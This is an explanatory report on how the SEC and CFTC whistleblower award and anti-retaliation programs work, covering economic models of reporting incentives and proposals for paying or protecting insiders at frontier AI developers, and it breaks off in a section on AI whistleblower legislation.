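# Whistleblower rewards and AI oversight: can paid or protected insiders make up for what examiners do not know?

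## How examiners work and how the SEC and CFTC pay for tips

Under a whistleblower reward program, a government agency pays people whose information helps it punish a breach of the law. Two US financial regulators run such programs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the markets in shares and bonds, and the firms that manage other people's investments. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) polices futures, swaps and other derivatives. Congress created both programs in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis, after SEC staff had failed for years to act on tips about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

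The usual argument for paying whistleblowers is that people inside a firm know things that outside officials cannot detect. Governments that want to supervise the developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have the same problem, probably in a worse form, since few officials have ever trained a large AI model. Whether insiders (current or former employees, contractors and officers) could make up for officials' lack of knowledge depends partly on what financial regulators' programs pay for.

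### What an examiner can see

An examiner is an official who inspects a regulated firm's records, systems and conduct from outside. The SEC's examiners work in its Division of Examinations, separate from the Division of Enforcement, which investigates and sues. An examination of an investment adviser usually starts with a letter asking for trading records, client accounts, fee calculations and the compliance manual. The examiners read a sample, compare it with outside records such as a custodian bank's statements, interview managers, and write to the firm about the faults they found. If something looks like a serious violation, they refer it to Enforcement. The CFTC leaves most routine inspection of futures firms to industry bodies, chiefly the National Futures Association, and oversees their work.

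Examinations rely on the firm's legal duty to keep certain records and hand them over, so examiners see mostly what the firm writes down and chooses, or has, to show. A fee charged twice will appear in the accounts, but an instruction given aloud won't, nor will a worry that engineers discussed in a chat channel the examiner has no reason to suspect exists. Examiners can ask for more, but they have to know what to ask for, and the people who answer them are normally the firm's lawyers and compliance staff.

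The technical gap is the difference between what a firm's experts know about its technology and what its examiners can find out and understand. Finding out and understanding are separate problems. Suppose a trading firm replaces its human traders with software. An examiner who learned the job by checking order tickets must now review code that the firm rewrites every few weeks, and may not understand it even if the firm hands over every line. The gap widens when the technology changes faster than the examiner's training, because the firm's engineers learn a new system by building it, while the agency must first notice the change and then hire or train someone. An insider can in principle help with both problems by identifying the file that matters and explaining what is in it.

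### Who can qualify for an award

The conditions are nearly the same at both agencies. Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC pays people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a "covered action", meaning a successful enforcement action with monetary sanctions over $1 million, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Monetary sanctions include penalties, repaid profits and interest. If another authority, such as the Department of Justice, wins a case based on the same information, the whistleblower can claim a share of the money from that case too. Only individuals, not companies, can claim awards, either alone or jointly.

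"Voluntarily" means the person came forward before the agency asked. The SEC refuses a claim if it had already sent the claimant a request or demand on the same subject.

In its report to Congress for fiscal year 2024, the CFTC gives three tests for "original information." The information must come from the whistleblower's independent knowledge or independent analysis; the agency must not already have it from someone else; and it must not come exclusively from a court allegation, a government report or the news, unless the whistleblower was the source. Independent knowledge means facts the person has that are not generally known to the public, and the person may have learned them at work, in conversation or by watching a business from nearby. Independent analysis is the person's own analysis, done alone or with others, and it can use public information.

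The second route opens the program to people who never worked at the firm. In October 2023 the CFTC awarded over $18 million to someone who combined material from nonpublic sources with an analysis of public data. In June 2024 it awarded over $4.5 million to a market participant from outside the offending company, whose observations were specific enough for staff to confirm fairly easily which company had broken the rules. Others in the market had known of or suspected the misconduct, but nobody else volunteered information. The programs therefore pay for expertise as well as inside information, at least where an expert can see a violation from outside.

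Compliance officers ordinarily cannot claim a reward for what they learn through their compliance duties, because the rules do not count it as original information. The CFTC makes an exception when the officer has reported the misconduct inside the firm and at least 120 days have passed without the firm acting. It first paid a compliance officer under this exception in March 2024, awarding about $1.25 million. A firm could hardly trust its compliance staff if they earned more by keeping quiet internally and reporting violations to the regulator for a reward, but the restriction falls on the people whose job is to find violations.

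Whistleblowers who took part in the wrongdoing can still receive an award. In June 2024 the CFTC awarded over $8 million to a company insider with some involvement in the misconduct, who gave direct evidence of their own intent and described what clients, co-workers and senior managers had done. A criminal conviction would have barred the claim, but culpability without a conviction only lowers the award percentage.

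### From tip to payment

A whistleblower first files a tip with the SEC or CFTC on a form called a TCR, for "Tip, Complaint or Referral". A lawyer can file for a client who wishes to stay anonymous. Lawyers often take these cases for a share of any award, so whether a whistleblower can find one depends on the likely size of the award. Anonymous whistleblowers must reveal their identity to the agency before they are paid. The agencies also have to keep whistleblowers' identities out of the files they release to others. In fiscal 2024, the CFTC's Whistleblower Office found that 52 document productions from investigative files involved information that could identify a whistleblower.

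Staff then sort the tip along with the thousands of others that arrive each year, most of which lead to nothing. If the agency opens a case and wins sanctions of more than $1 million, it posts a public Notice of Covered Action, which the whistleblower must watch for. At the SEC, a claimant has 90 calendar days to apply for an award, according to the agency's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*.

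The next steps are clearest at the CFTC, which described its procedure in a proposed rule, *Whistleblower Award Determination* (June 2026). The Whistleblower Office checks with the enforcement staff who ran the case and drafts a legal analysis. A panel of three to five officials from different parts of the agency then makes a preliminary determination of whether to grant an award and, if so, at what percentage. The claimant may contest it in writing. After considering any response, the panel makes a proposed final determination and the office notifies the commissioners, any one of whom has 30 days to call for a review by the full Commission. If none does, the decision becomes final. The average wait from the application deadline to the final order is more than two and a half years. Unlike an SEC claimant, a CFTC claimant can then challenge the amount in court.

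Claims fail at this stage for reasons largely unrelated to whether the tip was true. The SEC denies a claim when the information never reached its enforcement staff, or reached them but played no part in the case. Dodd-Frank also requires whistleblowers to submit their original information to the SEC itself, and the SEC denies claims from those who did not. An insider at a firm whose work is technically difficult therefore risks being denied an award because no official understood the tip well enough to use it.

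### How the agencies set the amount

Total awards in a case must be between 10% and 30% of the money the agency collects. If the SEC collects $20 million, the whistleblower receives between $2 million and $6 million, and if two people qualify, they share that sum. The $1 million threshold, however, is based on the sanctions that the agency or a court orders. If a firm is ordered to pay $20 million and pays none of it, the case is still a covered action, but the whistleblower receives nothing.

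| Money collected | Award at 10% | Award at 30% | Within the $5 million presumption (explained below)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | Nothing to share |
| $10 million | $1 million | $3 million | Yes |
| $16.66 million | $1.67 million | $5 million | Yes, just |
| $20 million | $2 million | $6 million | No |

The zero row occurred in practice in September 2025, when the SEC granted an award to someone who had helped its staff understand complicated transactions among numerous entities, pointed them to key witnesses and documents, and helped prepare subpoenas. This is close to a textbook case of the kind of knowledge an insider has filling a gap in what investigators know. The SEC had not collected any money by the time of the final order, and it paid the whistleblower nothing.

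Within the range, both agencies weigh much the same factors. Four can raise the percentage:

- the significance of the information, which the SEC treats as a critical driver and sometimes as the deciding factor between rival claimants;
- the help the whistleblower gave afterwards, such as explaining transactions or identifying witnesses;
- the agency's law enforcement interest, which is high when a fraud is still running or when part of it took place abroad, where staff struggle to gather evidence;
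- use of the firm's internal compliance system, which neither agency requires but both reward.

Three factors can lower an award: unreasonable delay in reporting, taking part in the misconduct or profiting from it, and interfering with the firm's internal reporting system. In fiscal 2025, the SEC cut eight awards for delay, four for participation or profit, and none for interference. The CFTC still gave over $4 million in August 2024 to an insider who had waited too long to report, because the violations would have been hard to detect without an insider's knowledge.

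Neither list includes harm averted. A whistleblower who stops a fraud before it has grown may earn credit for an urgent law enforcement interest, but the award is a percentage of the money recovered, which will be a smaller sum.

Weighing these factors takes time, even for small awards. According to the CFTC, judging a whistleblower's "degree of assistance" alone can mean reading hundreds of pages of investigative records, and staff could spend as much effort setting the exact percentage for a small award as for a very large one. The SEC addressed this problem in rules that took effect in December 2020. If it does not expect a 30% award to exceed $5 million, it presumes that the claimant gets the full 30%, provided there are no negative factors. The SEC can set the presumption aside if the claimant gave limited help or if a maximum award would be against the public interest. In the first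 year, the SEC applied the presumption in about 89% of cases with awards up to $5 million. Before the change, 46% of such cases had received the maximum.

In June 2026 the CFTC proposed to copy the rule. Its $5 million ceiling corresponds to about $16.66 million in collected sanctions. The CFTC calculated that about 82% of its awards since 2014 were $5 million or less, and that these made up about 10% of the dollars awarded. If the presumption had applied throughout, the CFTC would have paid more in roughly three in ten of the smaller matters, adding less than $4 million in total over twelve years. The agency rejected a $15 million ceiling because it would have brought about 32% of award dollars under the presumption. It also wanted to match the SEC because whistleblowers or their lawyers might otherwise come to prefer the SEC's program.

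The CFTC adopted the final rule on September 11, 2026, according to *CFTC Adopts 30% Presumption for Whistleblower Awards Under $5M* (Smoak, 2026), written for a law firm that represents whistleblowers and had supported the change. Newsroom America reported the approval the same day. The rule took effect on October 16, according to *CFTC Proposes Faster Whistleblower Award Process* (PolicyRisk, 2026), a page that tracks federal rules.

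Any ceiling of this sort can leave a whistleblower with a smaller award when the agency collects more. A whistleblower with a clean record can expect $5 million when the agency collects $16.66 million. When it collects $20 million, the agency goes back to weighing factors, and any percentage below 25 yields less than $5 million. SEC rules reduce this problem somewhat by forbidding the agency to lower a percentage merely because the award would be large. The CFTC has more freedom to reduce large awards, since its rules let it consider the "potential adverse incentives from oversize awards".

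### The two funds

Each agency pays awards from a separate fund, filled from the sanctions that violators pay, rather than from its ordinary budget or money owed to victims. At the end of September 2025, the SEC's Investor Protection Fund held about $319 million and the CFTC's Customer Protection Fund about $213 million. Congress ordinarily allows new deposits only when the balance is no higher than $300 million for the SEC or $100 million for the CFTC. If a fund cannot cover an award, the law directs further sanctions into it to make up the shortfall. The agencies must not consider the fund's balance when they set an award percentage, so a claimant should not receive less because the balance is low.

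Besides awards, the CFTC's fund pays for the Whistleblower Office and the agency's customer education work, so a very large award draws on the same account as the salaries of the people who process the next one. The SEC's fund covers no such expenses, apart from small sums for its Inspector General. Funding awards from penalties suits agencies that collect large ones. A supervisor that could not impose fines, or rarely did, would have to find the money elsewhere.

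### Protection from retaliation

An award, if there is one, comes years after the tip. Keeping their jobs is a more immediate concern for most insiders, and Dodd-Frank addressed that separately. It forbids employers to dismiss, demote, harass or otherwise punish people for giving the SEC or CFTC information about possible violations. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue and, under the securities provisions, can get the job back and recover double back pay. The SEC can also take legal action against the employer. The CFTC at first read its statute as giving it no such power, but reversed that view when it rewrote its whistleblower rules in 2017.

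The protection has a large gap, because it does not cover employees who report only inside their firms. The Supreme Court held this unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Digital Realty, which owns data centers, fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. He had not gone to the SEC, and Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information "to the Commission", so he could not use its anti-retaliation provision. An SEC rule had extended the protection to people who reported only internally, but the Court rejected that reading because the statute's definition was plain.

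Employees in his position can still use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects internal reports of certain frauds, mainly at publicly traded companies. It is a weaker remedy because the employee must first complain to the Department of Labor, normally within 180 days, and back pay is not doubled. The award factors favor someone who tells the compliance department first, but Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation provision does not protect that person until they have also told the SEC. A careful lawyer would therefore advise telling both at once, or the SEC first.

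The statute behind the CFTC program defines a whistleblower in almost the same words. The *CFTC Whistleblower Protection and Program Improvement Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would extend the statute's coverage to people who take their information to the Attorney General, to other federal, state or local regulators, or to members of Congress. It would also cover reports that people make as part of their job.

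The remaining protection deals with contracts. Many firms have staff sign confidentiality agreements when they join or leave, and an employee who reads one literally may conclude that calling a regulator would breach it. SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter without permission, although it knew of no employee whom the warning had stopped from contacting the SEC.

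The CFTC added a similar prohibition in 2017, as Private Banker International reported, and first used it in June 2024 against the commodities trader Trafigura. The firm's employment and separation agreements barred staff from sharing its confidential information with third parties and made no exception for law enforcement or regulators. The CFTC ordered Trafigura to pay $55 million, which also covered fraud and manipulation. Each rule protects only communication with its own agency about possible violations of the law that agency enforces. Neither would cover an agreement that kept an engineer from telling some other official about a danger that broke no securities or commodities law.

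## The case for paying insiders

Laws against retaliation reduce what an insider loses by reporting, but seldom eliminate the loss. An employee who sues and wins the job back returns to the managers who took it away, and no court can make other employers in the industry hire someone they distrust. The case for awards starts with this remaining loss. Masaki Iwasaki, a professor who has modeled whistleblower rewards, argues in *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to Be Unsubstantiated*, an article on the advocacy site Whistleblower Network News, that authorities should also pay insiders enough to reflect the risks, because bans on retaliation do not fully prevent dismissal or informal blacklisting.

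### Cheap to learn, costly to report

A bookkeeper who enters a false invoice, or a trader who overhears a colleague fixing a price, learns of the offense through ordinary work, without any agency paying for the discovery.

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analyzed crime as a choice made by weighing the gain against the likely punishment. Later work in that tradition mostly assumed that governments learn of violations only by spending money on police and investigators. In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), Yehonatan Givati objected that someone other than the violator, such as an employee, a neighbor or a relative, almost always knows already. Investigations use working hours that could have gone to something else, whereas an award only moves money from one person to another. The agency still has to read the tip, check it and win the case, so awards save resources mainly in discovering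 violations.

An insider who reports wrongdoing may lose friends, health and future jobs, while everyone else benefits. An award compensates the insider for some of these losses with money from the violator's penalties. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at the Swiss bank UBS, reported how it helped rich Americans evade tax. Givati (2018) recounts in *Of Snitches and Riches* that Birkenfeld lost any prospect of working in banking again, and that a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison for taking part in the scheme, ten more than prosecutors had sought. In September 2012, five weeks after he left prison for a halfway house, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) paid him $104 million under its own award program for information that had helped it collect more than $5 billion. His conviction would have disqualified him from an award at the CFTC.

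### Locating, explaining and deterring

A tip can show an agency where to look. Swiss bank secrecy kept the IRS from knowing which Americans held undeclared accounts until a banker described the scheme. Even a short tip may be enough, and the sender does not have to understand every detail.

Explaining the conduct takes longer than reporting it, because the insider has to go through documents with investigators, decode the firm's abbreviations and identify which engineer or accountant made the decision. In 2016 the SEC paid nearly $22.5 million to a former financial executive at Monsanto, whom it credited with "extensive assistance" as well as a detailed tip. Agencies need this help most when their staff cannot follow a firm's technology, and they need the insider to stay involved for months or years.

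Awards may also deter people whom nobody has reported yet. *Why Whistleblowing Works* (2024), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, uses Becker's terms to make the advocates' case that breaking the law is a rational business decision if the risk of detection and the penalty are low enough, and that a good award makes a participant better off reporting than carrying on. Suppose that 20 people know of a fraud and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 64%. An award that raises each person's chance to 10% raises the overall chance to 88%. If only three people know, the same award raises it from 14% to 27%, so a firm can protect itself by limiting how many people know.

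In practice, colleagues do not decide independently whether to report. Each may wait for someone else to take the risk, although the original-information rule favors whoever reports first. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, argues that larger rewards deter more because wrongdoers expect their colleagues to want the money. It cites a 2019 study that estimated the deterrent value of health care cases at over six times their immediate enforcement value.

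Deterrence is hard to see in award statistics, because a violation that never happens produces no tip and no payment. It also works only on people who know they are breaking a rule and consider the chance of being reported. A team that believes its product is safe will not expect a colleague to report it.

### The decision to report

An insider who weighs money, conscience and risk will report if

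p × r × S + m > c

Here p is the chance that the report leads to a successful case and an award, r is the award's share of the money collected, and S is the amount collected. The dollar value the person puts on everything else they get from reporting, such as a clear conscience or revenge, is m, and the personal cost is c.

If p = 5%, r = 20% and S = $20 million, a successful case would pay the insider $4 million, and a 5% chance of that is worth $200,000 on average. Suppose the insider earns $300,000 a year, expects a 50% chance of losing the job and would need two years to find another. The expected loss is $300,000, so an insider who considered only money would stay silent. The insider would report if m exceeded $100,000.

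| What changes | p | r | S | Expected award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 20% | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Lowest share the law allows | 5% | 10% | $20 million | $100,000 |
| Highest share the law allows | 5% | 30% | $20 million | $300,000 |
| Agency rarely succeeds with such tips | 1% | 20% | $20 million | $40,000 |
| Agency often succeeds with such tips | 25% | 20% | $20 million | $1 million |
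| Small penalty | 5% | 20% | $2 million | $20,000 |
| Very large penalty | 5% | 20% | $200 million | $2 million |
| Agency collects nothing | 5% | 20% | $0 | $0 |

Doubling p, r or S doubles the expected award, but some of them can change more than others. The law allows r to vary only threefold. S varies far more, but it depends on the size of the offense, the penalties the law allows and the firm's ability to pay, none of which a whistleblower office controls. The agency has more influence over p.

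For most people, p also matters more than simple multiplication suggests, because they would value a 5% chance of $4 million at less than $200,000. Economists commonly assume that an extra dollar means less to people the more they have. Under one standard version of that assumption, logarithmic utility, someone with $1 million in savings would accept about $84,000 for certain in place of the 5% chance. Doubling the chance to 10% raises that figure to about $175,000, while doubling the prize to $8 million raises it only to about $116,000. The wait lowers the value further. Discounted at 5% a year, an expected $200,000 paid in five years is worth about $157,000 today.

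If staff pick out a tip for investigation one time in five, win sanctions in half of those cases, and credit the tip with helping in half of the cases they win, the insider's chance of an award, p, is only 5%. An agency that learned to recognize twice as many good tips would double that chance, which would do more for a cautious insider than doubling the fines.

### How large an award should be

In Givati's 2016 model, an employer decides whether to break the law and an employee decides whether to report it. The employee loses something by reporting. The employee can also accuse an innocent employer, with some chance of succeeding. The government looks for the award that leaves society best off.

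An employer weighs the gain from breaking the law against the sanction multiplied by how much the violation raises its chance of punishment. Suppose a violation would earn a firm $5 million and the sanction is $20 million. The firm is deterred only if the violation raises its chance of punishment by at least 25 percentage points. If innocent firms are never punished, a 25% chance for guilty firms is enough. If false accusations succeed against innocent firms 10% of the time, guilty firms must face a 35% chance, and the agency may need to offer a larger award to bring in enough true reports.

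In the 2018 article, Givati concluded from the model that a less serious offense can call for a larger award than a serious one, because the law often punishes the lesser offense lightly. If a violation earns $2 million and the sanction is only $4 million, guilt must raise the chance of punishment by 50 percentage points rather than 25. Givati also concluded that two people with the same information may need different awards. A young employee at a start-up has more future earnings at risk than a car company employee about to retire, and so should get more.

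The award should also rise when true reports are likely to fail, since otherwise insiders will not report. More surprisingly, it should rise when false reports are likely to succeed. Givati argues that a larger award increases true reports more than false ones, and so restores some of the advantage of obeying the law. Givati also points out that the SEC and IRS criteria for setting awards reflect none of these factors. The SEC looks mainly at how useful and cooperative the whistleblower was, not at what they lost by reporting.

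Neither relationship holds at the extremes. The more reporting harms whistleblowers, the larger the best award, until the harm outweighs the good of preventing the violation. Givati finds that the best award is then zero, even though the employer will break the law. It is also zero once false reports succeed often enough, because an award large enough to deter the guilty would tempt too many people to accuse the innocent.

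Givati concludes that awards are better than investigators when the risk of false reports is small. This condition is hard to meet in a technical field. Officials who cannot judge an accusation will reject some true reports and accept some false ones. A larger award makes up for both errors at first but eventually makes things worse. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, reach a similar result from a model that includes the courts. In their model, severe retaliation justifies larger rewards together with tougher punishment of fraudulent reports, but such programs are not viable where courts are imprecise or punish false accusers lightly. The economic case for awards therefore depends on agencies and courts being able to tell a good accusation from a bad one.

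### Motives and exposure

Many people report wrongdoing with no prospect of being paid. Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur modeled such people in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (2009) to study how often an agency should act on complaints and how heavily it should punish. They compared three motives for reporting: easing one's conscience, doing what is best for society, and punishing the wrongdoer.

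Each motive makes m depend on something different. Someone who wants a clear conscience may get it by reporting, whatever the agency does next. Someone who wants to protect the public gets little from a report that the agency ignores, and may keep quiet if a ruinous fine would put innocent colleagues out of work. Someone with a grudge will prefer a larger fine. Heyes and Kapur found that the best policy depends on which motive one attributes to whistleblowers. It generally involves neither maximum penalties nor routine pursuit of every complaint, even when pursuit costs nothing.

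In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel give a different reason for not acting on every report. Their model concerns reports that the agency cannot verify. A wrongdoer threatens to punish a potential whistleblower if the agency ever intervenes. If the agency intervenes only after a report, intervention reveals that the whistleblower reported. The threat then applies only to those who report, and reporting stops. To make intervention weaker evidence of a report, the agency has to sometimes hold back after a report and sometimes intervene without one.

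Suppose retaliation would cost an employee $400,000 and the employer retaliates whenever the agency visits. If the agency visits after every report and never otherwise, reporting adds $400,000 to the employee's expected costs. If it visits 75% of the time after a report and 25% of the time without one, reporting adds only $200,000. The employer also learns less from a visit. If it initially saw a 10% chance that the employee had reported, a visit raises its estimate to 25% instead of 100%. With the award figures used earlier, ignoring a quarter of reports would cut the expected award from $200,000 to $150,000, so the employee would lose $50,000 in expected award but save $200,000 in expected retaliation costs.

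Because of the blurring, some true reports go nowhere, and the agency sometimes troubles firms that nobody has accused. A program of routine examinations provides much of the same cover with few of these drawbacks, because a firm that expects an inspection every couple of years cannot tell which one followed a tip. Insiders therefore benefit from examiners even when the examiners find little by themselves.

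### Why the award must stay below the sanction

If an award were larger than the sanction, a firm and its employee could make money by breaking the law and reporting it. With a $20 million sanction and a $24 million award, for example, they could split the $4 million difference. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker (2026) give this as the reason for an upper limit on awards. Dodd-Frank caps awards at 30% of the sanction, far below the point where the scheme would be profitable, so the same pair would lose $14 million.

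An award below the sanction leaves room for a bribe. If a firm faces a 5% chance of a $20 million sanction, the employee's silence is worth $1 million to it, while the employee's expected award is $200,000. Any payment between those sums could leave both better off. Givati extended the 2016 model to cover such bribes. In practice, though, the firm would have to pay everyone who knew, and someone who took the money might still report.

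Large awards can cause problems even when they are well below the collusion limit. Because the award is a percentage, it grows with the fraud, so an insider who is confident that nobody else will report has a reason to wait. Agencies reduce awards for delay, but this helps only if staff can tell when the insider first knew. The False Claims Act lets private people sue those who defraud the US government and keep between 15% and 30% of the recovery. *Whistle Blowing*, a formal model of the Act, also finds a gap between what pays the whistleblower and what benefits society.

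Large awards may also discourage people from warning their employer first. In *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, also on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Iwasaki presents a model in which a moderate government award increases internal reports. An employee who can stop a crime early gives up a possible award but avoids the misery of being the public accuser later. Once the award is large enough, most employees would give up too much by reporting internally, so they go straight to the agency. This may not matter much for a fraud that has already happened, but if a danger is still developing, the managers who could stop it learn of it later.

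Firms may also respond before any wrongdoing occurs. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) models employers who decline to hire productive workers because those workers could later report them. The model is deliberately simple, and De Mot presents this response as a possibility rather than a measured effect. A firm could get much the same protection by hiring the workers and telling them less.

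### A proposal for AI

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most advanced AI models, recommended federal whistleblower protections and rewards for staff of frontier developers, the companies that train those models. It also called for guarantees that companies would not withhold earned economic benefits to punish staff for criticism about risk.

Beri, of the University of Oxford, and Baker, of the research organization RAND, proposed a fuller plan in March 2026. They want a central office to receive and investigate tips about the AI industry and pay awards at or above the SEC's rates. The office could help enforce domestic AI rules, export controls on AI chips, and any future international agreement to limit AI development. They know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more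 theoretical than their own.

To learn why people report, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent about 90 to 180 minutes researching each case, using interviews, press reports and academic work. Where they could not establish a fact, they gave a range.

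| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organization they reported | at least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | at least 87% |
| Had a grudge | at least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Did not trust anyone to act on the tip | 40–83% |

The whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied often had several motives, and only Harry Markopolos, an outsider who reported Madoff's fund, may have acted for money alone. Half of them first reported inside their organization, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it.

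Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample of 30 cases is small and includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show what distinguishes successful reports from failed ones, or people who report from those who keep quiet. It also favors famous cases, which probably explains why only 13% sought anonymity. They partly address the bias toward famous cases by noting that a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who could have won large awards, also found integrity, justice and altruism to be the leading motives.

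The 27% figure is weak evidence of what awards would achieve. Only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them, and the sample leaves out people who stayed silent because no money was on offer, the group awards are meant to reach. The argument for paying insiders rests more on Givati's theory and on laboratory experiments such as Butler, Serra and Spagnolo's *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2017), in which rewards made reporting more likely without substantially displacing other motives.

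The retaliation figures support the claim that c is high, at least for whistleblowers who become well known. Beri and Baker want the law to forbid retaliation, and they would offer witness protection to people threatened with violence and special visas to informants abroad. They also propose anonymous tips, strong computer security, publicity to build trust, and an advice service for people unsure whether they have seen a violation. To the objection that money attracts false tips, they reply that the number of false tips matters less than how many succeed. If false tips often succeed, firms may expect a fine whether or not they obey the law, which leaves them little reason to obey it.

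Beri and Baker draw on Givati to argue for awards above the SEC's 10–30%, because a developer may gain a great deal by breaking the rules and AI staff may give up lucrative careers if they report it. However, they use only the part of Givati's result in which the best award rises. In the 2016 model, the best award is zero when the personal cost to the whistleblower is high enough. That level may be very high if the violation could do enormous harm, but Beri and Baker do not try to estimate it.

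A higher award percentage would not help much. Suppose an engineer stands to lose $5 million by reporting and sees a 5% chance of success. If the sanction is $20 million, even an award of the whole amount is worth only $1 million on average. At a 30% share, the sanction would have to reach about $333 million to cover the loss. If the office handling tips were good enough to raise the chance of success to 50%, a sanction of about $33 million would be enough. Beri and Baker recommend generous staffing and funding so that the office can process tips well, but they leave it to others to work out how.

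## The case for protecting insiders without paying them

Only about a quarter of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had a financial motive. People who favor protection without payment are thinking of insiders without that motive, who would report if they could keep their jobs and knew whom to tell. On this view, an AI engineer stays silent because they fear dismissal, have signed a confidentiality agreement, or doubt that the law covers their concern, and an award several years later doesn't help with any of these problems.

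Writing for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organization, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that a ban on retaliation places little burden on developers because it sets no safety standard and delays no product. Developers only have to refrain from retaliating against people who lawfully give the government information about wrongdoing. The idea also has support in both American parties, and even commentators who usually put innovation first, such as the venture investor Martin Casado, reacted favorably to California's version.

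Protection also covers people who would not qualify for an award. An award requires a penalty, but a firm can fire an engineer over a report that leads only to a quiet repair. Bullock and Arnold's main evidence that insiders have useful information is that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers. This gives less support to the case for protection alone, because it shows that inside information is valuable but not that insiders would have provided it without the money.

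### The British regulators' objection

The best-known official argument against rewards comes from Britain's financial regulators. After the banking scandals of the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission asked them to study American practice. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, replied in July 2014 with a note to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*.

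The two regulators found no empirical evidence that awards had raised the number or quality of reports. Awards went to the few people whose information led to a large fine and did nothing for everyone else. A British scheme would also need a costly system for judging claims. The regulators feared that people would make malicious reports or entrap colleagues for the money, that fewer would report through their firms' own channels, and that defense lawyers would use the awards to discredit witnesses. They preferred to improve the internal channels, and in 2016 they began requiring banks and insurers to make a senior director, the "whistleblowers' champion", responsible for those channels.

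The point about the unpaid majority holds no matter how well awards work, but the empirical claim was weaker than it looked. The SEC's program was barely three years old in July 2014, and its cases take years, so the lack of evidence proved little either way. In *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2021), Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo reviewed the standard objections and found little evidence in the American record that rewards bring in many false or malicious tips. Eliza Lockhart reached a similar view in *The Inside Track* (2024), a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defense and security think tank. Lockhart examined reward programs in North America and recommended that Britain use rewards against economic crime.

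British policy has moved the same way, though mostly at other agencies. In 2023 the competition authority raised its maximum reward for informing on a cartel from £100,000 to £250,000. In February 2024 Nick Ephgrave, the director of the Serious Fraud Office, called for paying whistleblowers. In November 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, opened a scheme modeled on the American ones. It offers 15% to 30% of the tax collected when a tip brings in at least £1.5 million. A report of a dangerous AI model may bring in no money, so the British shift is only partly relevant to AI.

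### Whether money displaces conscience

Payment might also discourage people who would have come forward anyway. In the terms used earlier, an award adds p × r × S but may reduce m, which includes the value the person puts on doing right. If an award worth $200,000 on average lowered m by $250,000, fewer people would report.

Psychologists and economists have found such displacement outside whistleblowing. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent Israeli high school students door to door to collect for charity. Unpaid students collected the most, those promised 10% of the takings collected somewhat less, and those promised 1% collected the least. The researchers paid the students from their own funds, so the charity lost nothing. The small payment seems to have led students to see collecting as a badly paid job rather than a good deed.

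For *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel described illegal conduct at work to more than 2,000 people and varied whether the law offered a reward, protected those who reported, required them to report, or fined them for staying silent. Money mattered most when respondents did not find the misconduct very offensive. When they did, a reward was often unnecessary, and a small one could make reporting less likely. The workplace was hypothetical, so respondents were not risking their careers.

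In a laboratory experiment by Butler and colleagues, which used small amounts of real money, rewards increased reporting and displaced little of people's other motivation to report. The experiment also varied whether other people could judge the whistleblower. Participants who expected to be judged were more likely to report when the public could see the harm, and less likely when it could not. An engineer who warns of an accident that has not happened is in the second situation, because colleagues and the public see a disrupted product launch and no victims.

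The experiments are a better argument against small rewards than against large ones, because none of them tested anything like a multimillion-dollar award or used subjects who already earned several hundred thousand dollars a year. They also suggest that the case for not paying insiders is strongest when insiders believe the danger is grave, as many AI safety staff do.

### What the laws and bills would protect

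If insiders are protected but not paid, the terms of that protection matter a great deal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private-sector employees. They rely on federal statutes for particular industries, state laws and court decisions. The most important rule for AI staff has been section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects reports that an employer has broken a law or regulation, but not reports of something dangerous but legal.

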